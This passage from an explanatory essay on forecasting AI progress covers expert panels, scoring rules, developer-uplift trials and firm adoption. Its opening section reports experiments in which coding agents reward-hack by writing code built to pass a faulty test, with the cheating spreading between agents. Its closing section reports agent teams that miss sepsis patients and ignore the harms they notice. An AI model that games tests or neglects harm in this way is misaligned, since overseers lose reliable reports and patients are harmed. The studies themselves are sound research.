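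Researchers can study groups of agents under controlled conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

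Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The increase probably came from an extra sentence in the team instructions, rather than from teamwork. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave single agents the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

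Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. Agents may have used the cheat as a working example even when it was labelled unacceptable.

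Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, 11% of the remaining agents cheated in the first round after the cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of the remaining agents were cheating after three rounds.

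A forecast scaled up from the behaviour of unexposed agents would have been far too low. In another experiment, 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty. At that rate, two or three of the 191 unplanted agents in each network would have cheated, whereas 30% is about 57. Cheating depended on whether agents could see a cheat, and group size by itself made little difference.

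The results do not give a general rate at which cheating spreads. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test. The ranking of models may not last. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

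### Choosing a method for each kind of question

It makes sense to forecast a broad index such as the ECI by fitting a curve and putting most of the uncertainty into the growth rate. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel in an average, so the index can follow its trend even when several of its components depart from theirs.

A forecast of a particular ability needs a wider interval, and a forecaster can often calculate how wide. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the forecaster expects the success rate per step to be between 97% and 99.5% next year. The success rate for the whole task then lies between 22% and 78%, a much wider range than the one for each step. For a first achievement, such as the proof of a famous conjecture, the forecaster should ask how many targets there are and how many attempts people will make with AI. If both numbers are large, the forecaster should give an early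 success a higher probability than the difficulty of a typical target suggests.

To predict collective behaviour, a forecaster needs to experiment on a group that resembles the real one. A firm that plans to run 200 coding agents with a shared record could plant one bad change that passes its automatic checks, then count how many agents copy it with and without a warning. The firm should test with the instructions and reviewers it will use in practice, because a single sentence was enough to change the behaviour of Vaid's agents. It should also run several separate groups, because agents that influence one another are not independent observations. With only 12 networks, Vaid had little statistical power to tell whether the pattern of links between agents mattered.

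The firm would need to repeat the experiment when it changed models. Even then, it would have tested only the behaviour it thought of. Cotra's list of mistakes is a reason to assign some probability to behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

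## Asking experts and superforecasters

Many questions about agents, such as how much of Americans' work AI will assist in 2030, can't be settled by an experiment and have no long series of measurements to extend. Researchers can instead ask experts for estimates, a method called expert elicitation. The main example in AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The institute plans to survey the same people about once a month for at least three years.

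### Whom to ask

LEAP's organisers wanted to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 339 of them completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

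People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Of about 4,000 experts on the organisers' lists, only 280 took part, and the rest of the panel came through recommendations and other routes. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% of respondents worked at the top AI labs, compared with 18% of invitees. When the organisers gave more weight to under-represented groups, their main results hardly changed. But weighting corrects only for recorded traits. If people who think AI is overrated tend to ignore such invitations, whatever their age or employer, the weighted forecasts will still be too high.

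The four expert groups gave similar forecasts, and superforecasters expected only slightly less progress. The public expected AI to assist 10% of work hours in 2030, while the experts expected 18%.

Recruiting forecasters differently can change the answers more. AI Digest found 421 forecasters, mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reports that the group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Benjamin Todd joined LEAP months later and forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, yet was still more optimistic than most of the panel. The members of AI Digest's group with the shortest timelines did no better than the others, so optimism alone does not explain the group's success.

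### Rewarding honest answers

LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and adds prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. For yes-or-no questions LEAP uses the Brier score. When it asks for percentiles of a quantity, it uses a score that penalises errors unequally. If f is the forecast for percentile q and x is the outcome, the penalty is

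q(x − f) when x is above f, and (1 − q)(f − x) when x is below f.

For a 75th percentile forecast, the penalty is 7.5 if the outcome is 10 points above the forecast and 2.5 if it is 10 points below. Raising the forecast by a point reduces the penalty by 0.75 in the first case and adds 0.25 in the second. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty until the forecaster thinks a lower outcome has a 75% chance, so forecasters expect the smallest penalty when they report their honest 75th percentile.

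Prizes can weaken this incentive. If only the best few forecasters win, an extreme answer may have a better chance of coming first than a sensible one that many people share. Forecasts for 2030 also can't be scored before 2031, so LEAP includes questions whose outcomes will be known sooner. Its organisers plan to check whether people who do well on those questions hold different views about the long run from other forecasters.

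Panellists also write down their reasons, which came to 1.7 million words in three surveys. These can show where a disagreement starts. Two experts who disagreed about 2030, for example, already disagreed about recent progress. One called the progress of the last three years "qualitatively immense", while the other saw nothing in much the same period to justify expecting rapid progress.

### Medians, means and disagreement

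LEAP reports medians for most questions because a single extreme answer can't move them far. If five people put the chance of an event at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%. The median represents a typical forecast in the group but doesn't show that one person thinks the event is likely.

Medians also fail when answers have to add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide their probability between slow, moderate and rapid progress. The first gives 70%, 20% and 10%, the second gives 10%, 70% and 20%, and the third gives 20%, 10% and 70%. The median for each scenario is 20%, so the medians add up to only 60%. LEAP uses means for such questions.

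When asked about work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts gave medians between 9% and 30%. That range shows how much the experts disagreed, but not how unsure each one was. To include both, the organisers fit a smooth curve to each expert's percentiles and mix the curves. The middle half of the mixture runs from 7.3% to 34.6%.

The variance of a mixture of experts' forecasts is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their mean forecasts. If two experts expect 10% and 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, both parts equal 100, so each is half of the total. LEAP found a similar split across all the questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, with 49% of the variation coming from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. A typical expert's standard deviation is therefore about 0.7 times the whole panel's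 (the square root of 0.49), so a minister who consults only one expert will hear too narrow a range, even if that expert is candid. The split depends on the tails of the experts' probability curves, which the organisers had to assume. A mixture of forecasts may be poorly calibrated even when each forecast is well calibrated.

### A vote mistaken for a probability

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and a match for the best human workers in the rapid one. Panellists predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the progress made. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the organisers' paper reported as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of that scenario.

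Those are different quantities, as titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A footnote described the answers in yet another way, as the probability that panellists would choose a scenario. That probability equals the chance of the scenario only if the panel is certain to judge correctly.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her expected share is

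0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

LEAP scored the question by squared error, which rewards the mean, so 36% was also her best answer. Under absolute error, which rewards the median, her best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case.

An expert with the same view of the panel who answers 23% must think rapid progress is only 4% likely, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is about 23%. Someone who misread the question as asking for a probability would give the same answer if they thought rapid progress was 23% likely. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it this way, and the full question ran to more than three pages. The published average probably mixes both kinds of answer in unknown proportions, and no later calculation can separate them.

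The organisers corrected the paper, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This matches the question they asked, though respondents may have answered a different question. The organisers defended asking about a future vote on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened, and a vote gives them a result to score forecasts against. titotal accepts their point that the paper's main findings rest on other evidence, but would ask for the probability of a scenario directly and add scoreable questions, such as what share of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid.

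Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected in a comment on titotal's post that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. A panellist who expected less progress had no lower option, so a forecast for "slow" covers everything from stagnation to fairly capable robots.

### The 2026 surveys

In spring 2026, LEAP again asked its panellists about a future vote, this time for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To count, the AI would have to outperform a very good professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the probability at 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI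 Timelines* (2026). If the panel does reach that majority, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Quoting 2050 without its condition makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. An expert who gave exactly these answers would put the overall chance at 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It would reach 50% only in the later 2050s.

In the same survey, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The longest measured so far was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert also expected agents to reach a time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median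 superforecaster by 2028.

LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can also measure how panellists' views change. In 2025 and again later, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If LEAP had surveyed a separate sample each time, differences this small could have come from including different people.

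Careful wording can still exclude an event that many readers would count. In a later survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that on 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

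### Conditional questions

Conditional questions can show which future evidence would reduce disagreement between two groups. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 8 people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Participants gave the probability that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. METR defined this as a two-year period in which effective compute grew by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. Participants then gave the probability again, assuming various test results.

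| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption cut the gap from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. A real result of this kind should therefore settle much of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. Assuming high scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, hardly changed either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. A condition that someone already thinks very likely can't raise their forecast much. If C is the condition and A the event, the probability of A given C can't exceed P(A)/P(C), so someone who gives the event 8% and the condition 90% can raise their forecast to at most 8.9% when they learn that the condition holds.

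METR also asked the experts and superforecasters how likely four extreme events were, including world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups' medians rose when participants assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Their written reasons suggest that this was partly because the two groups were imagining different worlds. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on that. The superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. The medians could easily change in a larger study, since there were few participants and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude.

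LEAP has since used conditional questions on a larger scale. The median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Some of that difference may come from other things panellists associate with rapid AI progress.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts deliberated in four stages over four months (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). When the institute scored the AI benchmark questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions this result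 because LEAP's panellists had just underestimated progress on a coding benchmark too. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the firm that maintains the list of superforecasters, cites trial evidence that teams consistently predict better than individuals, but months of deliberation in the 2022 tournament did not remove the error that both groups shared.

Todd's review of October 2026 covers several newer forecasts, many of them from LEAP.

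| Measure | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier companies | $100 billion for the two by July 2026 |
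| Work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | Not given | 5.7% |

The coding result is imprecise. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a score of 33%, while Todd gives 53%. According to a reader's comment on the Institute's post, the 33% means that the model solved five of 15 problems. Both scores exceed the median expert's forecast of 14%, which is about two problems out of 15.

Most forecasters, Todd among them, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. An analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, similarly found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. AI Digest's group also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, about three times the actual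 share.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd thinks company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

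### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd attributes much of his own error to relying on an older trend. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. Cotra also started from the long-run trend in her January forecast. LEAP's time-horizon question allows a rough test of this explanation. The forecast rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of the year implies a doubling every 216 days, slower even than METR's 196-day trend since 2019. At the 131-day rate measured since 2023, the forecast would have been nearly six hours. On the older trend, the horizon would reach eight hours in August 2027, whereas the median expert said 2030. These trends are for the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon would have to grow much more slowly to justify the experts' answers. Relying on the old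 trend explains part of the error, but experts must also have expected a further slowdown.

Todd's other explanation is that he had been thinking of benchmark scores as rising in a straight line, but that does not explain the low forecasts for FrontierMath. The best score was 2% in late 2024, before o3, and LEAP told its panellists that it was 19% in April 2025. A straight line through those two points reaches nearly 90% by the end of 2026. Panellists who forecast less than 32% expected progress to slow sharply, perhaps because OpenAI had reported 24% for o3 in December 2024 and the lower April figure made progress look stalled.

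Forecasters may also have relied on base rates, meaning how often or how quickly similar things have happened before. One LEAP expert wrote that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years". This rule is sound for GDP and employment, where it gave good forecasts, but poor for a benchmark that a developer can improve on with a single new model. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes the reverse among people who became known for extending capability trends, whose technical forecasts held up while their forecasts about politics and culture mostly did not.

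Outdated starting figures, which Todd does not list as a cause, explain a surprising amount of forecasting error. AI Digest's group forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have $16 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The result was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey had given the group a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The starting figure was therefore too low by a factor of 1.36. The group also expected 3.4-fold growth from that figure, while actual growth was 4.8-fold, so their growth forecast was too low by a factor of 1.40. About half of the error thus came from the starting figure in the question. The forecast also shows that the group was thinking exponentially, but with too low a growth rate.

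For the forecast on assisted work, LEAP showed panellists a starting value of 2%, which a later version of the same study replaced with 4.1%. Their forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 therefore implied a doubling. The actual figure rose from 4.1% to 5.7%, an increase of about 40%, so the panellists overestimated the growth even though their forecast of the level was too low.

Todd's scorecard can't show how large the general bias is. It covers few questions, and their outcomes are related, since a better model will usually raise the mathematics score, the coding score and the time horizon together. Five independent outcomes, each with an even chance of exceeding the median forecast, would all exceed it about 3% of the time, but they would do so half the time if a single common cause determined all five. Todd also took part in the panel, chose which forecasts to review and judged the results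 himself.

Scoring forecasts for the end of 2026 in October finds underestimates first, because a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as early as July, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until 31 December. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may yet prove too high. The 2022 tournament doesn't have this problem on questions that have reached their deadlines. Its forecasters also guessed too low, which is better evidence of a lasting tendency than several more benchmarks from 2026 would be.

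## Estimating effects on individual workers and on organisations

Many forecasters who underestimated AI's benchmark scores correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had a large effect on GDP or employment. Both can be true because a gain on one task usually produces a smaller gain across a whole job, and a still smaller one across a firm. Forecasters need to know the uplift from AI to estimate its effect on a worker. For a firm, they also need to know how much of the work AI does not speed up.

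### METR's two trials

The most careful way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first such trial. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. After they had made their predictions for a task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

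In a trial using AI models from early 2025, software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. The slowdown is no longer a good guide to AI's effect on developers in general, because the models are old and the participants knew their code unusually well. The error in the developers' own estimates is still relevant, because much of the newer evidence on productivity gains from AI consists of such estimates.

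METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR reported in February 2026 that AI reduced the returning developers' task times by an estimated 18% and the new developers' by an estimated 4%, but both confidence intervals included zero.

These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30 to 50% said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing to take part.

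An example shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 24 minutes each. Her total falls from 20 hours to 13.6, a saving of 32%. If she keeps three of the four tasks on which AI helps out of the trial, the remaining tasks take 14 hours by hand and 12.4 hours with AI, so the measured saving is only 11%. She will keep out more such tasks as agents improve, so a series of trials could show little change while uplift was rising quickly.

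METR could instead assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR is also considering shorter trials with higher pay.

The central estimates correspond to an uplift of 0.84 for all 16 developers in the first trial and 1.22 for the ten who returned for the second. These two estimates are a poor basis for extrapolating a trend. The interval for the second runs from 0.92 to 1.61 before adjusting for the missing tasks, and the models changed between the trials and have changed several times since.

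### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Uplift is also hard to project because people change what they do when AI speeds up some tasks. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours making four changes to code. AI then halves the time per change, and the engineer makes eight changes in the same four hours. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. If the engineer divides the day sensibly, the value of the work rises by a factor between these two figures.

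The range of estimates widens as AI improves. In METR's example, if a change to code used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones. Under one simple assumption about what the engineer's work is worth, its value becomes 2.24 times as high. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that somebody does only because AI has made it quick. For example, an interactive chart that would have taken a week by hand adds a week to the measured time savings, even if nobody needed it.

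Records of agents' work mostly measure the new tasks. METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without an agent. The estimates implied that staff were 1.5 to 13 times as fast with agents, which METR treats as a rough upper limit on their uplift. METR checked one person's work by hand and found that about 47% of the estimated time was for work that person would not have done without AI.

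Researchers can also ask workers directly about value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median answers were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value. On one version of the value question, they put their uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. By these answers, the gain more than tripled in a year, from 30% to 100%, but they expected it to grow by only half in the next, to 150%. However, the March 2025 figure covers the period in which the first trial measured a slowdown. The two groups differ, so this doesn't prove the survey wrong, but if people exaggerate early uplift more than recent uplift, the true growth was faster than their answers imply. METR's own employees, who know about the trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

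### Customer service at Alibaba

Firms outside the software industry can run larger trials, because they handle millions of similar cases. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 recently hired customer service workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba over four weeks in early 2024. Alibaba gave a randomly chosen half of them an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The workers could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, so the assistant was much less independent than an agent.

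Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Workers used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. When they did, the estimated reductions were 27.6% and 4.1%. A forecaster who applied these larger figures to everyone with access would predict reductions more than three times too large.

The result also depends on what the firm measures. The assistant raised customer ratings, but customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, which they did after 38% of chats. The workers whom customers had rated highest before the trial got worse on both measures. These workers handled several chats at once and spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted a routine that had worked well. A firm with many such workers could have seen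 its service get worse, even though the tool's average effect was positive.

Identifying the problem took 36 seconds of the average 466-second chat. Even if the assistant had done this instantly and changed nothing else, chats would have been less than 8% shorter.

### The bottleneck formula

The same arithmetic applies to any job in which AI speeds up only some of the work. If p is the share of working time that AI affects and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then

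total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose an agent does 30% of a programmer's job five times as fast as the programmer would. The other 70% takes as long as before and the 30% shrinks to 6%, so the job takes 76% of the original time. The programmer is 1/0.76, or about 1.3, times as fast. An infinitely fast agent would raise this only to 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

The same formula gives the effect on her firm. If a fivefold speedup on one task makes programmers 1.3 times as fast overall, and programming takes up 40% of the time between a customer's request and the release, the customer gets the release only about 1.1 times as fast.

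The share p has to reflect how work time was divided before AI arrived. METR describes a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with an agent, four times as fast as by hand, and four hours in meetings. Without the agent, that day's work would take 20 hours, which looks like an uplift of 2.5. But if the researcher split the day equally between coding and meetings before getting the agent, the formula gives 1.6.

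The formula also assumes that people need every part of the job in fixed proportions. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) shows that the formula gives the smallest possible gain for someone who divides their time well. The largest possible gain is s, which is reached when the faster work can replace all the rest. For the programmer, the gain could be anywhere between 1.3 and 5. It would be about 1.6 if the programmer kept spending 30% of the day on the faster work and did more of it.

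There is some evidence against the strictest version, in which researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. Kwa points out that if this were true and researchers spent half their time coding, no agent could make them produce more than twice as much code. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much, so either code can partly replace other research work or much of the extra code was of little use.

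### Queues, costs and reorganisation

A firm can also gain less than the formula implies, because extra output at one step can slow the next. Suppose a reviewer can check ten changes a day and programmers submit eight. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and varying review times, a change takes an average of 1/(10 − 8) days, or half a day, to get through review. At 9.5 submissions a day, the average rises to two days. If programmers become 1.3 times as productive and submit everything they write, they send the reviewer 10.4 changes a day, which is more than the reviewer can check, so the backlog grows without limit.

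Review is already under this kind of pressure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of code that agents submitted to public projects, found that each change from GitHub's Copilot took several human reviews, and concluded that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses blogs and online discussions to develop a theory that review determines whether a coding agent improves or harms software, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review. The theory is based on practitioners' opinions, but it suggests that the same agent could improve software at one firm and harm it at another.

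Agents also cost money. If a programmer costs $800 a day and the agent adds $200, the firm pays 25% more for 30% more output, so output per dollar rises by only 4%. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 and found that one organisation in five had limited its use of AI because of running costs (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

A firm can remove a bottleneck by reorganising, for instance by moving programmers into review or by dropping checks on low-risk changes. The best evidence that this raises revenue comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. A random group of the startups learned how other firms had reorganised production around AI. This group found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue, while its demand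 for labour did not change. The revenue gains were largest in the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup should expect a much smaller gain than the average. Startups also have few established routines to undo, so older firms may find reorganising harder.

Older firms may lose output before they gain any. Suppose reorganisation costs a firm 5% of its output for nine months and then adds 10%. The firm would break even after 13.5 months, so a survey at the end of the first year would show a loss for the year. A forecaster who extrapolated from that survey would wrongly predict a long-run loss.

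### Adoption and profits

Official surveys show that a minority of American firms use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17 to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. The share had reached a quarter by December 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, instead of only in producing goods or services, so a curve fitted to this series should start after that date.

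*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses data from the same survey, found that 57% of the firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. So p is likely to be small for the firm as a whole.

McKinsey's respondents come from larger organisations that are keener on AI, and nearly nine in ten of these organisations use it regularly. Eighty percent of those who use AI in their own work said it had made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. That 37% was about the same as in 2025, although more organisations had moved beyond pilot projects. The bottleneck formula predicts this contrast, but bottlenecks may not be the cause. People overestimate their own gains, and a real gain can be too small to identify in a company's accounts. The share of respondents reporting a contribution to profit could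 also stay flat while the contribution grew at firms that already had one, though the share of organisations reporting large effects was flat too, at 6%.

Nearly three-quarters of the organisations with large effects had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Successful firms may have more money and better managers for such projects, so the startup experiment is better evidence that redesign causes the gains.

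Firms have recently predicted their own adoption of AI well. According to TechInformed, slightly more than 20% expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. They have been much worse at predicting AI's effect on their workforce. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to reduce their headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. In the latest survey, 39% expect one. If the ratio of reported to expected reductions stays the same, about 17% will report one in 2027, though a single year is weak evidence for that ratio.

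### Agents that do whole jobs

All of this evidence comes from a period in which agents did parts of jobs. The case for expecting larger effects is that agents able to do whole jobs would leave no slow part behind. The bottleneck formula itself shows how quickly the result could change:

| Share of the job that agents speed up | Total speed-up if that part is 5 times faster | Total speed-up if it is 50 times faster |
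|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 5 | 50 |

Making agents ten times faster adds almost nothing to output while they do 30% of the work, but multiplies it by ten once they do all of it. The flat profit figures are therefore weak evidence about profits once agents can do nearly everything.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can review code as well as write it, so that a change no longer waits days for a colleague. Developers would specify what they want and step in when the stakes are high or an agent is uncertain. AI may also reduce the need for coordination. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI did as well on product ideas as teams without it.

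The argument's arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the last few percent of the job. *The End of Code Review* mentions work for which a named human must be legally accountable. If such work takes up 5% of the original time, a firm cannot become more than 20 times as fast, however capable its agents are. A forecaster should identify the tasks that will remain with people and estimate what share of the original time they take, since a small error in that share matters more than a large error in the agents' speed.

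### Teams of agents

An organisation that gives whole jobs to agents will often divide the work among several of them, and a team can behave differently from its members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. In each team, a manager agent divided a programming task among the other eight.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the patients provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. Of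 the 28 patients with sepsis in the test, the teams' programs missed 16 or 17 more on average. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they more often ignored the problem or treated it as somebody else's. Across all the models, the single agents' advantage fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. An AI model labelled these behaviours from the transcripts. The explanation held up less well on a second task, recommending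 news articles without spreading misinformation.

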